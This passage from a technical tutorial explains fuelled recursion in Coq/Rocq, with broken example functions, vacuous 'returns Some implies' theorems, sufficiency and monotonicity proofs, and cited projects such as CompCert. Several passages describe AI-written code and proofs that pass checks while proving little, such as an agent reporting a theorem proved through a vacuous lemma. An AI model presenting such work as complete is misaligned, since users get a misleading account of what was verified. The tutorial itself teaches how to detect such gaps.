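The broken function still has its base case, so it returns `Some 0` on 0 if it has any fuel. On a positive n, it calls itself on n until the fuel runs out, then returns `None`. The theorem holds because the function returns `Some` only on 0, where the result is correct.

In this case, writing the proof by hand can expose the bug. Someone who copies the proof for `bits_f` will get stuck because the recursive call is now on n itself. If that call returns y, the induction hypothesis gives n < 2^y, but the goal includes 2^y ≤ n. To finish the proof, they must first prove that `bits_same` returns `Some` only on 0, and stating that lemma reveals the bug. An automated prover can find and use the same lemma, then report that the theorem is proved.

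The third broken version is a wrapper around the correct `bits_f`, with the fuel fixed at 10:

```coq
Definition bits10 (n : nat) : option nat := bits_f 10 n.
```

`bits_f` needs one more unit of fuel than the number has binary digits, so ten units are enough for numbers with up to nine digits, the largest of which is 511. `bits10` therefore returns `Some 9` on 511 and `None` on every number from 512 up. Testing 511 and 512 would reveal this limit, but an author who tests only 0, 1, 5 and 100 would miss it because all four results are correct.

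The theorem for `bits10` needs no new proof, since it is `bits_f_correct` with the fuel set to 10:

```coq
Theorem bits10_correct : forall n k,
  bits10 n = Some k -> is_bits n k.
Proof. intros n k H. exact (bits_f_correct 10 n k H). Qed.
```

It also looks better than the original because its statement no longer mentions fuel, so a reader who sees only this theorem has no reason to suspect a limit of 512.

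*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this worry comes up with AI-written code, though in Lean. The researchers had language models write specifications and implementations for about 3,000 LeetCode programming problems. A second model then reviewed the 3,667 implementations that passed all their tests. It rejected 270 of them, about 7%, because they recursed on fuel in a way that could hide nontermination on untested inputs. This was the most common reason for rejection. The tests could not have ruled out such nontermination, because the researchers had excluded any test with a list or string of more than 128 items.

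The 270 rejections are only suspected bugs. The pipeline overrode the reviewer after two retries, so some problems kept an implementation that the reviewer had rejected. Nine of those with suspect fuel were among the 300 problems for which Wang and colleagues proved the implementations correct, and in all nine the fuel was enough for every valid input. That is a small sample, and the other implementations have no proofs. But the nine proofs do rule out a fuel bug in their cases, because this project's correctness theorem states that the output is right for every valid input, without the condition "if it returns". An implementation that ran out of fuel and returned a wrong default would make the theorem false.

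### The vacuity probe

A cheap way to look for a degenerate function, one that answers on too few inputs, is to try to prove the worst about it:

```coq
forall fuel n y, f fuel n <> Some y
```

If the proof succeeds, `f` never returns `Some`, and its correctness theorem is vacuously true because its condition never holds. For `bits_loop`, the proof takes one line once `bits_loop_none` is available. If the attempt fails, `f` may still never return `Some`, since the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. A run that returns `Some` is better evidence than a failed attempt because it disproves the statement.

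The refutation shows only that there is an answer somewhere. `bits_same` passes the probe because of its answer on 0, so it pays to repeat the attempt on a restricted set of inputs:

| Function | Inputs with an answer | "Never returns `Some`" | Restriction that makes it provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bits_loop` | No inputs | Provable | Not needed |
| `bits_same` | Only 0 | False | n > 0 |
| `bits10` | 0 to 511 | False | n ≥ 512 |
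| `bits_f` | All, with enough fuel | False | None exists |

The restriction n > 0 is easy to guess because the code treats zero separately, but n ≥ 512 is hard to guess without first noticing the 10 in the wrapper. Good restrictions to try are those that limit the input to one recursive branch at a time, and then to values larger than any in the tests.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, automate a related check for AI-written Lean proofs. Their program replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, `VacQ`, and tries to compile the original proof. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They added the check after a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed their other tests. One language model had translated the formal statement back into English, and another had judged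 the translation faithful. Only a review of the proof showed that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other.

The same replacement would expose `bits_loop_correct`, whose proof works for any `P`. It would miss `bits_same`, because that proof has to show that 0 is the right answer on 0. It can also miss a function that never returns `Some`, if the proof contains a step that depends on the form of the conclusion, such as splitting an "and" into two goals. Trying to prove directly that `f` never returns `Some` does not depend on how the original proof is written.

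### Other statements with the same gap

Some statements have the same weakness as those with the condition "if it returns `Some`", but are harder to recognise because they lack that wording. A simple test for both kinds is to replace the function everywhere in the statement with one that always returns `None`, and check whether the statement is still true. This tests the statement, unlike the vacuity probe, which tests the function.

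One variant uses a `match`:

```coq
Theorem bits_f_ok : forall fuel n,
  match bits_f fuel n with
  | Some k => is_bits n k
  | None => True
  end.
```

This statement is equivalent to `bits_f_correct`, even though it has no "if" and seems to deal with both outcomes, because the `None` case only requires `True`, which always holds. Changing `True` to `False` alone would make the statement false, because `bits_f` returns `None` at fuel 0. A repair also has to specify how much fuel there is.

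Functions that return a Boolean can hide exhaustion completely. This one checks whether n is a power of two by halving it until it reaches 1:

```coq
Fixpoint pow2_f (fuel n : nat) : bool :=
  match fuel with
  | O => false
  | S k => (n =? 1) || (Nat.even n && pow2_f k (div2 n))
  end.
```

The natural theorem is that if `pow2_f fuel n = true`, then n is a power of two. `pow2_f` satisfies it, but so does a checker that always returns `false`. With fuel 10, `pow2_f` accepts 512 and rejects 1024. It returns `false` both when n is not a power of two and when it runs out of fuel, so the caller can't tell which happened. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) avoids this problem in a fuelled interpreter written in Rocq by nesting one option inside another. The interpreter returns `None` if it runs out of fuel, `Some None` if the program gets stuck on an operation that makes no sense,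 and `Some (Some v)` if the program produces the value v.

Equality between two fuelled functions is a common goal when a model has optimised some code and needs to show that its behaviour is unchanged. `forall fuel n, f fuel n = g fuel n` is true if both functions always return `None`. If the original `f` is known to return `Some`, the equality is a strong result, because `g` must then return `Some` as well. However, the equality is often false for two correct functions. With fuel 4, for example, `bits_f` returns `None` on 13, while the version with its two matches swapped returns `Some 4`. An author may therefore weaken the theorem to "if both return `Some`, the answers are equal", which is true whenever either function always returns `None`.

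Round-trip theorems are supposed to show that decoding undoes encoding. Here is a version for a fuelled decoder:

```coq
forall fuel x y, decode fuel (encode x) = Some y -> y = x
```

A decoder that rejects everything satisfies the theorem. The theorem rules out a decoder that returns the wrong data, but despite the name "round trip", it doesn't prove that decoding recovers the original data. That would require `decode fuel (encode x) = Some x` for some amount of fuel.

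The most convincing disguise is a hypothesis that the fuel is adequate:

```coq
Definition adequate (fuel n : nat) : Prop :=
  bits_f fuel n <> None.

Theorem bits_f_total : forall fuel n,
  adequate fuel n ->
  exists k, bits_f fuel n = Some k /\ is_bits n k.
```

This theorem only restates `bits_f_correct`, although its name implies total correctness. Its conclusion that an answer exists follows directly from the hypothesis, because "adequate" means only that `bits_f` returned something other than `None`, which must be `Some k` for some k. If someone replaces `bits_f` with `bits_loop` throughout, the theorem remains true because no amount of fuel is ever adequate.

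A hypothesis that doesn't mention the function can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the author intends "the fuel is larger than n" but writes `(forall m, m < fuel)`, which means the fuel is larger than every natural number. No natural number satisfies this, since `fuel` is not less than itself. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates AI-written specifications for Rust programs, gives the general rule that any program satisfies a specification whose precondition is always false. Charalambous and colleagues' tool reports a proof of this kind as inconclusive rather than successful. Mei and Douglas's placeholder check should catch it too.

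The hypothesis `n < fuel` has neither fault, because it doesn't mention `bits_f` and for every n there is fuel that satisfies it. If it replaces `adequate`, the theorem is false for `bits_loop`, and proving it for `bits_f` requires showing that the fuel doesn't run out.

### When soundness is enough

For some functions, such as proof checkers and certificate validators, a missing answer does no harm. Their only dangerous failure is accepting something wrong. The "returns `Some` implies" theorem, usually called soundness for a checker, rules that out. If a sound checker runs out of fuel on a valid certificate, this inconveniences the user but doesn't lead them to believe anything false.

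Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues rely on this in *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023). They wrote a type checker in Coq for Martin-Löf type theory, a logic from the same family as Coq's own, and they distinguish three properties. Soundness means that every expression the checker accepts has the type in question. Completeness means that the checker accepts every expression it should. Termination means that it always returns a verdict on suitable inputs.

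Termination is by far the hardest to prove. The checker has to compute with types to compare them, and showing that these computations end takes a deep theorem about the whole logic. Proving that theorem was the main work in a development of about 30,000 lines. The soundness proof for the checking functions takes only a few lines of tactics, because the functions closely follow typing rules that had already been proved sound. Because the two proofs are separate, a sound checker could run before anyone had proved that it terminates.

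To run it inside Coq, Adjedj and colleagues use a fuelled version. They give it an expression and a type, let Coq compute the result, and apply the soundness theorem to get a proof that the expression has that type. `bits_f` can do the same on a small scale:

```coq
Example thirteen : is_bits 13 4.
Proof. apply (bits_f_correct 5 13 4). reflexivity. Qed.
```

Applying the theorem leaves the condition `bits_f 5 13 = Some 4` to prove. `reflexivity` proves it by running the function and comparing the results. The theorem doesn't guarantee an answer, but this run produced one and the kernel checked it, so the user doesn't have to prove separately that the fuel is sufficient or that the function terminates. With `bits_loop` in place of `bits_f`, `reflexivity` would fail, leaving `is_bits 13 4` unproved. It would also fail with only four units of fuel, but the user could try again with more.

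This defence applies only to individual successful runs. The example about 13 is no evidence that `bits_f` returns `Some` on 14, and a thousand successful runs of `bits10` on inputs below 512 are no evidence that it succeeds on 513. The defence works best when somebody watches each run and has another way to do the job if it fails.

A "returns Some implies" theorem isn't enough for a function whose purpose is to deliver a result. A compiler that rejects every program satisfies the theorem, and so does a decoder that rejects every file. Once a compiler or decoder is extracted to OCaml and put into a product, users who get `None` can't add fuel.

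Soundness is also not enough if the caller treats a failure as information. It guarantees that `pow2_f` is right when it returns `true`, but guarantees nothing about `false`. The same goes for a fuelled search for security holes with the theorem "if it reports a hole, the hole is real". The search may find nothing because it ran out of fuel, so the theorem doesn't justify shipping the code on that result.

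Soundness alone also cannot establish general claims about a checker, such as decidability. Adjedj and colleagues prove that type checking for their logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure gives the right verdict on every suitable input. To do this, they had to prove completeness and termination as well as soundness, and they built the decision procedure from a second version of the checker that uses no fuel.

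## Proving that enough fuel exists

Sufficiency is the obligation that a "returns Some implies" theorem leaves open. For a fuelled function `f`, it is this statement:

```coq
forall x, allowed x -> exists fuel y, f fuel x = Some y
```

The predicate `allowed` specifies the inputs on which `f` should work, such as nonzero divisors for a division function. It must not mention `f`, because the statement could then become circular, as `bits_f_total` did. Sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the answer `y` is right, since a function that returns `Some 0` on every input whenever it has any fuel also satisfies it. Total correctness therefore needs the "returns Some implies" theorem as well.

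### The order of the quantifiers

`bits_f`, which counts binary digits, should work on every number, so its sufficiency statement needs no `allowed`:

```coq
forall n, exists fuel k, bits_f fuel n = Some k
```

The fuel comes after n here, so it may depend on n. Putting it first gives a statement that looks almost the same and is false:

```coq
exists fuel, forall n, exists k, bits_f fuel n = Some k
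```

This would require one amount of fuel that works for every number. No such amount exists, because for any amount F, the number 2^F has F + 1 binary digits and `bits_f` needs F + 2 units of fuel for it. The wrapper `bits10`, which fixes the fuel at 10, fails for this reason.

A fixed amount of fuel can still be enough if the inputs are bounded. Numbers below 2^64 have at most 64 binary digits, so a wrapper with 65 units of fuel is fine for 64-bit machine integers, provided its theorem includes the hypothesis `n < 2^64`.

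Plain sufficiency has a practical drawback: it doesn't tell the wrapper how much fuel to use. Rocq doesn't let an ordinary function take the number out of an `exists` proof and compute with it, because extraction erases proofs. The standard library offers a way around this, a search that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until some amount works, and that Rocq accepts once it has a proof that the search will succeed. But it's usually simpler to prove a stronger statement with an explicit bound:

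```coq
forall fuel n, n < fuel -> exists k, bits_f fuel n = Some k
```

Plain sufficiency follows by choosing `S n` as the fuel, and a wrapper can compute `S n` directly.

### The proof for `bits_f`

The proof uses the lemma `div2_lt`, which states that half of a nonzero number is smaller than the number:

```coq
Theorem bits_f_enough : forall fuel n,
  n < fuel -> exists k, bits_f fuel n = Some k.
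Proof.
  induction fuel as [| f IH]; intros n H.
  - inversion H.
  - destruct n as [| m].
    + exists 0. reflexivity.
    + assert (L : div2 (S m) < S m)
        by (apply div2_lt; discriminate).
      destruct (IH (div2 (S m))) as [y Hy]; [lia |].
      exists (S y). cbn [bits_f]. rewrite Hy. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

With no fuel, the hypothesis `n < 0` is impossible. With fuel `S f` and n = 0, the function returns `Some 0`. If n is positive, the hypothesis is n < f + 1, so n is at most f. Half of n is smaller than n and therefore smaller than f, so the induction hypothesis applies to the recursive call. If that call returns `Some y`, the function returns `Some (S y)`.

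The recursive call is on half of n, so the induction hypothesis has to cover every number. The script therefore introduces n only after starting the induction. Introducing n first would give a hypothesis about n alone, and the proof would get stuck even though the theorem is true.

This theorem is false for every broken version. `bits_loop` returns `None` at n = 0, where it should return `Some 0`. `bits_same` doesn't halve n before the recursive call, so applying the induction hypothesis would require n < f, but only n ≤ f is known. No other proof would work, because `bits_same` returns `None` on 1 with any amount of fuel.

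The bound n + 1 is generous: an input of a million gets 1,000,001 units and needs 21. For positive n the exact requirement is log2 n + 2, where log2 rounds down: log2 13 is 3, which gives 5. An induction on that formula runs into trouble at n = 1. The recursive call is then on 0 with one unit left, which is enough, but the formula asks for two, because Rocq's library defines log2 0 as 0. Restating the bound with a power of two avoids the exception:

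```coq
forall f n, n < 2 ^ f -> exists k, bits_f (S f) n = Some k
```

The induction now works because halving n matches lowering the exponent by one. The standard library has a lemma that a positive n is less than 2^(log2 n + 1), so setting f to log2 n + 1 gives the bound log2 n + 2.

The value of the tighter bound depends on how the program stores its numbers. With `nat`, the input already has n layers of `S`, and `S n` adds one more, so the looser bound adds almost no overhead. If the input is a 64-bit binary number, n + 1 units of unary fuel could require more than 10^19 layers, while 65 layers are easy to build.

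### A wrapper with no missing answers

With the bound in hand, an author can hide the fuel and return a plain number:

```coq
Definition bits (n : nat) : nat :=
  match bits_f (S n) n with
  | Some k => k
  | None => 0
  end.
```

Theorem bits_some : forall n, bits_f (S n) n = Some (bits n).
Proof.
  intros n. unfold bits.
  destruct (bits_f_enough (S n) n) as [k Hk]; [lia |].
  rewrite Hk. reflexivity.
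Qed.

Theorem bits_correct : forall n, is_bits n (bits n).
Proof.
  intros n.
  exact (bits_f_correct (S n) n (bits n) (bits_some n)).
Qed.
```

`bits_some` shows that no input reaches the `None` branch, so the 0 is never used. Changing it to 999 would change no value of `bits`, and both proofs would still compile. If a type has no convenient default value, the author can fill the branch using the proof that it is unreachable. Extraction then turns the branch into an assertion that always fails.

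`bits_correct` establishes total correctness. Its statement has no "if" condition and doesn't mention fuel, so a mistake in the bound makes it false. For example, if the wrapper called `bits_f n n` instead of `bits_f (S n) n`, it would wrongly return 0 for 1 and 2 but give the right answer for every other number. On 0 it would run out of fuel, but the default it returns happens to be correct. Tests on larger numbers would miss this mistake, but it would make `bits_correct` impossible to prove.

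The proof of `bits_f_enough` relies mainly on `div2_lt`, the same fact that the `Function` command and the accessibility method require before Rocq accepts the definition. It is the termination proof that fuel had postponed. An author who wants total correctness therefore saves little work by choosing fuel, and an AI agent that stops at `bits_f_correct` has not done this proof.

### A bound for JavaScript regular expressions

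Postponing the termination proof can be worthwhile when the proof depends on facts about the finished program. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2024) translates about 33 pages of the JavaScript standard into Coq, line by line. Those pages define how to match a string against a regular expression (regex), a search pattern such as `a*`, which matches any number of a's.

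Most functions in the standard recurse on the parts of the regex, which Coq accepts. The main exception is `RepeatMatcher`, which handles repetition. To match `a*`, it matches `a` and then calls itself on the same regex further along the string. The regex doesn't get smaller, so Coq rejects the definition. De Santo and colleagues tried other approaches, including encoding termination in the types, before adding fuel. They wanted to keep the translation close to the standard's pseudocode and be able to update it when the standard changes.

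Their functions return one of three results instead of a plain `option`: `Success` with a value, `Failure` if one of the standard's assertions is false, or `OutOfFuel`. A regex that doesn't match the string gives a `Success` whose value is `mismatch`. A caller can therefore tell "no match" from running out of fuel, which is impossible with a Boolean function like `pow2_f`.

The initial fuel for `RepeatMatcher` is

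min + remaining characters + 1

where min is the number of repetitions that the regex still requires. JavaScript rejects an optional repetition that consumes no characters. So each time `RepeatMatcher` calls itself, either it has completed a required repetition or it has consumed at least one character. The sum of the two numbers falls by at least one, and the extra unit pays for the last call.

The regex `(?:|a){2,}` shows that the bound can be exact. It repeats "nothing or an a" at least twice, and tries "nothing" first. On the string "aa", the calls to `RepeatMatcher` nest like this:

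| Call | Required repetitions left | Characters left | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two required repetitions match nothing. After that, each repetition must consume an a, and the fifth call reaches the end of the string.

This argument assumes that matching the inner regex never moves backwards in the string. De Santo and colleagues had to prove that for every matcher the standard can generate. Their invariant is that a matcher either reports a mismatch or passes control to the next step, at the same position or a later one in the same string. The proof is by induction on the regex, and the fuel bound for `RepeatMatcher` is a lemma inside it. A termination proof written before the definition would have needed this invariant before the matchers existed. (Some JavaScript patterns read the string from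 right to left. For those, the proof reverses the direction and counts the characters on the other side.)

The final theorem is that if a regex passes the standard's validity checks and compiles to a matcher, the matcher does not return `OutOfFuel` on any string. A separate theorem shows that every regex that passes the checks compiles, so the compilation condition does not make the result vacuous. Another theorem rules out `Failure`, so matching always ends in a `Success`.

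A bound like this limits how deeply the calls nest but not the total work they do. When a matcher backtracks and tries another alternative, the new attempt gets as much fuel as the old one had. The number of calls can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the string while the fuel grows only linearly, so a function can satisfy sufficiency and still be far too slow to use.

### Functions that may run forever

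Some correct functions can't satisfy sufficiency for all inputs. For example, no amount of fuel will make an interpreter produce a result for a program that never finishes. The interpreter's author could limit `allowed` to programs that finish, but would then need to define "finish" without referring to the interpreter.

Software Foundations has one for Imp, a small language with assignments, conditionals and while loops. An inductive relation, written `st =[ c ]=> st'`, holds when command `c`, started in state `st`, ends in state `st'`. The textbook's fuelled interpreter is `ceval_step`, and its obligation is that whenever the relation gives a result, some amount of fuel finds it:

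```coq
forall c st st',
  st =[ c ]=> st' ->
  exists i, ceval_step st c i = Some st'
```

The proof is by induction on the evaluation, and the textbook leaves most of it as an exercise. The interesting case is a sequence of two commands. Suppose i1 units of fuel are enough for the first command and i2 for the second. The interpreter gives both commands the same amount, so i1 + i2 units are enough for each, and the sequence itself takes one more. This step relies on monotonicity, which means that adding fuel doesn't change an answer already found with less.

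For a program that loops forever, the relation gives no result, so the theorem requires nothing of the interpreter. An interpreter that always returns `None` still doesn't satisfy the theorem, because the command `skip` ends in the state where it started. The textbook also proves the converse, a "returns Some implies" theorem in which the relation is the specification. Together the two theorems show that the interpreter and the relation agree on every program that finishes.

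An error in the relation weakens both theorems. If the relation had no rule for while loops with a true condition, an interpreter that returned `None` on those loops would still satisfy them. The risk is greater when one language model writes the relation and the interpreter, since it can leave the same case out of both.

For a similar language, *Mechanized semantics* (Leroy, 2010) also covers executions that run forever. It describes them with a second relation, defined independently of the interpreter, and includes a lemma showing that the interpreter returns no answer on them, however much fuel it is given.

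No wrapper can supply enough fuel for every program that finishes. If a Rocq function could compute a sufficient amount from the program and its starting state, we could decide whether any program halts by running the interpreter with that much fuel. A result of `None` would mean that the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this. Leroy proves that for each command and state, the interpreter's result stops changing at some amount of fuel, but the proof needs the law of excluded middle as an axiom and doesn't show how to compute that amount.

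One can often find a bound on the fuel that an individual program needs. Nowak and Rusu prove that a while loop terminates exactly when some finite amount of fuel makes it return its result. To show that a particular loop terminates, one chooses an amount of fuel and proves by induction that it is enough.

In some projects the fuelled interpreter is itself the definition of the language, which is called functional big-step semantics. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (Kumar and Myreen, 2018) describes this approach for HOL, another logic in which every function must terminate, and calls the fuel a clock. A program finishes if some clock value gives a result, and diverges if the interpreter times out at every value. There is no separate relation to compare the interpreter against, so a mistake that makes it time out on a program that should finish becomes part of the language's definition. Readers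 have to look for such mistakes by running programs or by proving that particular ones finish.

Kumar and Myreen acknowledge that many people dislike the clutter that clocks add, and they show how to use clocks more sparingly. In an interpreter for Imp, for example, only while loops need a clock, because the interpreter handles the other commands by recursing on their parts.

### Fuel for a function nobody can prove terminates

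The Collatz function shows how little Rocq's acceptance of a fuelled definition reveals. Starting from a positive number, halve it if it is even, and replace n by (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that this always reaches 1. With fuel, a function that counts the steps is easy to write:

```coq
Fixpoint collatz_f (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
  match fuel with
  | O => None
  | S k =>
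      if n =? 1 then Some 0 else
      match collatz_f k (if Nat.even n then div2 n
                         else div2 (3 * n + 1)) with
      | Some s => Some (S s)
      | None => None
      end
  end.
```

Rocq accepts it for the same reason as `bits_f`. From 17 the sequence is 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the function returns `Some 9` if it has at least 10 units. A short induction proves the "returns Some implies" theorem: if the function returns `Some s`, then s steps lead from n to 1. The sufficiency statement is

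```coq
forall n, 0 < n -> exists fuel s, collatz_f fuel n = Some s
```

This is the Collatz conjecture, which was still open in November 2026. *Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation* (Verger-Gaugry, 2026), written that month, states that nobody knows whether some starting numbers lead to sequences that grow forever.

Testing can't prove that enough fuel exists for every starting number. Sinclair-Banks (2026) reports in *Mathematics may not yet be ready for such problems* that computers had checked every starting number up to 2^71 by May 2025, and all of them reach 1. There is no obvious formula for the fuel either. Elsenhans (2026) found that the number of steps is typically about log n / log(2/√3), or roughly seven times the natural logarithm of n. For 27 that gives 23 steps, but the real number is 70. Proving an upper bound on the number of steps for every n,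 however large the bound, would prove the Collatz conjecture.

A small change to the function can make it possible to prove that enough fuel exists. *Up or down at every integer* (Vasilyev, 2026) changes the rule for numbers that leave remainder 9 or 15 when divided by 16, sending n to (n + 1)/2 instead of (3n + 1)/2. Every sequence then provably reaches 1. The guard checker treats both versions the same because it checks only the fuel.

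Few programmers will write `collatz_f` by accident, but a model may add fuel to a function without having determined whether the original terminates. Neither the accepted definition nor the partial correctness theorem shows whether it does. Trying to prove that enough fuel exists is a good way to find out.

### How much fuel to give a compiled program

A program that runs outside Rocq needs a specific amount of fuel. A wrapper with a proven bound computes this amount from the input. Without a bound, programmers usually choose a number so large that they don't expect the program to use it up.

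Some optimisations in CompCert, a C compiler written and verified mostly in Coq, repeat a calculation until the result stops changing. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report that the limit for such searches is 10^12 iterations, after which the function returns a default or an error. At a million iterations a second, reaching that limit would take more than eleven days.

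Monniaux and Boulmé defend leaving out the termination proofs because these can be harder to write than the proofs of partial correctness, and because a user can't tell a compiler that never finishes from one that takes absurdly long. This defence works for CompCert because its main theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. A search that runs out of fuel may leave the user without a compiled program, but it can't produce a wrong one. The same defence would be weak for `bits10`, which runs out of fuel on 512 within microseconds.

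CompCert stores the 10^12 in binary, which takes 40 digits. As a `nat`, it would be a chain of 10^12 `S` cells, which would take up 16 terabytes in OCaml at 16 bytes each. But binary numbers are less convenient as fuel. Subtracting one doesn't remove a constructor, so CompCert needs a custom induction principle to recurse on them.

CompCert-SSA, a variant of the compiler with additional optimisations, keeps unary fuel and avoids the memory problem with a trick. The Coq code declares `fuel` as an axiom, a natural number with no stated value. Extraction replaces it with this line of OCaml:

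```ocaml
let rec fuel = S fuel
```

The line creates a cell that points to itself. Each time the program removes an `S`, it gets the same cell back, so the fuel never runs out. A "returns Some implies" theorem holds for every amount of fuel, so it covers whatever number the axiom stands for.

With this trick, `fuel` is one fixed number in Rocq, chosen before any input, so `bits_f fuel n` provably returns `None` for some n. A total correctness theorem about that call would be false, even though the extracted program never runs out of fuel. If the underlying recursion doesn't terminate, the extracted program hangs or crashes, whereas one with finite fuel would eventually return `None`.

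The cell that points to itself also isn't a natural number, and some programs can detect this. OCaml has an operator that tests whether two values are at the same place in memory. Monniaux and Boulmé give a small program that removes one `S` from `fuel` and uses this operator to compare the result with the original. One can prove in Coq that the program never returns `true`, since no natural number equals its own predecessor. But when the program runs, it returns `true`, because both values are the same cell.

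Monniaux and Boulmé know of no problem that the trick has caused in CompCert-SSA, though they consider the large binary constant cleaner. The extracted code can distinguish the circular fuel from a large constant only if it has access to such a memory comparison on natural numbers. Code that uses the trick should also avoid arithmetic on the fuel. For example, `add fuel 1` would never finish, because `add` removes one `S` at a time from its first argument until it reaches zero.

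## Proving that more fuel never changes the answer

Sufficiency guarantees that every allowed input has some amount of fuel that works. It doesn't guarantee that a larger amount also works, or that it gives the same answer. Monotonicity does:

```coq
forall fuel fuel' x y,
  fuel <= fuel' -> f fuel x = Some y -> f fuel' x = Some y
```

A function is monotone in its fuel if adding fuel can turn `None` into an answer but never removes or changes an answer. For example, `bits_f` returns `Some 4` on 13 with five units of fuel. If `bits_f` is monotone, it also returns `Some 4` with 14 units, the amount that the wrapper `bits` supplies.

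### The proof for `bits_f`

```coq
Theorem bits_f_mono : forall f1 f2 n k,
  f1 <= f2 -> bits_f f1 n = Some k -> bits_f f2 n = Some k.
Proof.
  induction f1 as [| f1 IH]; intros f2 n k Hle H.
  - discriminate H.
  - destruct f2 as [| f2]; [lia |].
    destruct n as [| m].
    + exact H.
    + cbn [bits_f] in H |- *.
      destruct (bits_f f1 (div2 (S m))) as [y |] eqn:E.
      * rewrite (IH f2 (div2 (S m)) y ltac:(lia) E). exact H.
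      * discriminate H.
Qed.
```

The proof is by induction on the smaller amount of fuel. If that amount is zero, `bits_f` returns `None`, which contradicts the hypothesis that it returned `Some k`. Otherwise both amounts are positive. If n is zero, both runs return `Some 0`. If n is positive, both runs call `bits_f` on half of n with one less unit of fuel. The run with less fuel returns an answer, so its recursive call must have returned `Some y` for some y. By the induction hypothesis, the other run's recursive call also returns `Some y`, and both runs add one to y.

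The proof never uses the fact that halving makes a number smaller, so it is easier than the sufficiency proof and would also work for the step-counting function `collatz_f`, which nobody has proved terminates. Software Foundations proves the same property of its Imp interpreter by the same induction.

Monotonicity implies that two amounts of fuel can never give different answers:

```coq
Theorem bits_f_agree : forall f1 f2 n k1 k2,
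  bits_f f1 n = Some k1 -> bits_f f2 n = Some k2 -> k1 = k2.
Proof.
  intros f1 f2 n k1 k2 H1 H2.
  apply (bits_f_mono f1 (f1 + f2)) in H1; [| lia].
  apply (bits_f_mono f2 (f1 + f2)) in H2; [| lia].
  congruence.
Qed.
```

The proof gives both runs f1 + f2 units of fuel. The extra fuel changes neither answer, and the two runs are now identical, so the answers are equal. Software Foundations uses this argument to prove that Imp is deterministic. If the evaluation relation allows a command to end in two states, the interpreter reaches each with some amount of fuel, and those two runs must agree, so the states are the same.

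For positive n, agreement also follows from `bits_f_correct`. But when n = 0, `is_bits` holds for every k, so the correctness theorem would allow `Some 0` at one amount of fuel and `Some 7` at another. Agreement matters most when a specification allows several answers, as specifications for parsers and search procedures often do.

### A function that answers only at even fuel

Monotonicity doesn't reveal whether a theorem is vacuous. `bits_loop` is monotone because it always returns `None`, so there is no answer for more fuel to change. Monotonicity only compares a function's results at different amounts of fuel, so it can't reveal that every answer is missing, or that every answer is wrong.

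What it adds to sufficiency is easiest to see in an artificial example:

```coq
Definition bits_even (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
  if Nat.even fuel then bits_f fuel n else None.
```

Every answer from `bits_even` is also an answer from `bits_f`, so `bits_even` satisfies the "returns `Some` implies" theorem. It also satisfies plain sufficiency, since 2n + 2 is even and larger than n. But a wrapper that supplies n + 1 units would work only on odd numbers. For example, it gets `Some 4` on 13, where it supplies 14 units, but `None` on 12, where it supplies 13.

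All answers from `bits_even` on a given input agree, but adding fuel can turn an answer into `None`. On 13, the result switches between `Some 4` and `None` as the fuel rises, so agreement is weaker than monotonicity.

No two of the three obligations imply the third:

| Function | Every answer is right | Some fuel works for every input | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bits_f` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `bits_loop` | Yes | No | Yes |
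| `bits_even` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `Some 0` whenever fuel is positive | No | Yes | Yes |

An author can still prove a wrapper correct without monotonicity. `bits_correct` didn't need it, because `bits_f_enough` covers every amount of fuel above n, including the amount the wrapper supplies. The same approach would work for a wrapper that gives `bits_even` exactly 2n + 2 units, but if someone changed that to 2n + 3, the wrapper would fail on every input. With a monotone function, raising the fuel is always safe, so a proof that one amount works for an input also covers every larger amount.

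### Why most fuelled functions are monotone

The recipe from Nowak and Rusu puts the body of the function into a separate `F`, whose argument is the function to call. `F` is called monotone if, whenever `g` gives all the answers that `h` gives, `F g` gives all the answers that `F h` gives. If `F` is monotone, the fuelled function is monotone in its fuel. The version with no fuel gives no answers, so the version with one unit loses none. If the version with k + 1 units gives all the answers of the version with k, applying `F` to both shows that the version with k + 2 gives all the answers of the version with k + 1.

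For `bits_f`, `F` calls its argument on half of n, then adds one to the answer or returns `None` if the call did. Replacing the argument with one that answers more inputs, without changing any existing answers, can therefore only add to the answers `F` gives. `bits_even` doesn't fit the recipe because it uses the fuel for something other than deciding when to stop. A function that does fit can fail to be monotone only if `F` does something other than return `None` when a recursive call returns `None`.

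Nowak and Rusu need `F` to be monotone to define what a function returns with infinite fuel. If a function is monotone, raising the fuel changes its result on each input at most once, from `None` to an answer, so every input has a final result. `bits_even` has no final result on 13.

Rocq accepts a fuelled definition whether or not it is monotone. Lean's `partial_fixpoint`, which lets users define recursive functions without a termination proof, checks for monotonicity before accepting a definition. According to the chapter *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* in Lean's reference manual, the check even rejects a harmless function that finds an element's position in a list. Like `bits_f`, that function matches on the result of its recursive call, adds one to an answer, and returns `none` for `none`. Lean can accept such functions if the author combines the results with standard operations that always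 pass `none` up. The check is stricter than necessary, but it prevents the mistake described next.

### When `None` means two things

Many functions need to report failure even when they have plenty of fuel. A parser, for example, has to reject text that doesn't match its grammar. If it returns `None` both for "no match" and for "out of fuel", code that reacts to a failed match will react the same way when the fuel runs out.

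Take a parser that tries rule A and falls back to rule B:

```coq
Definition parse (fuel : nat) (s : string) : option tree :=
  match ruleA fuel s with
  | Some t => Some t
  | None => ruleB fuel s
  end.
```

Suppose the text is `8-4-2`. Rule A groups it from the left, as (8−4)−2, and needs three units of fuel. Rule B groups it from the right, as 8−(4−2), and needs one.

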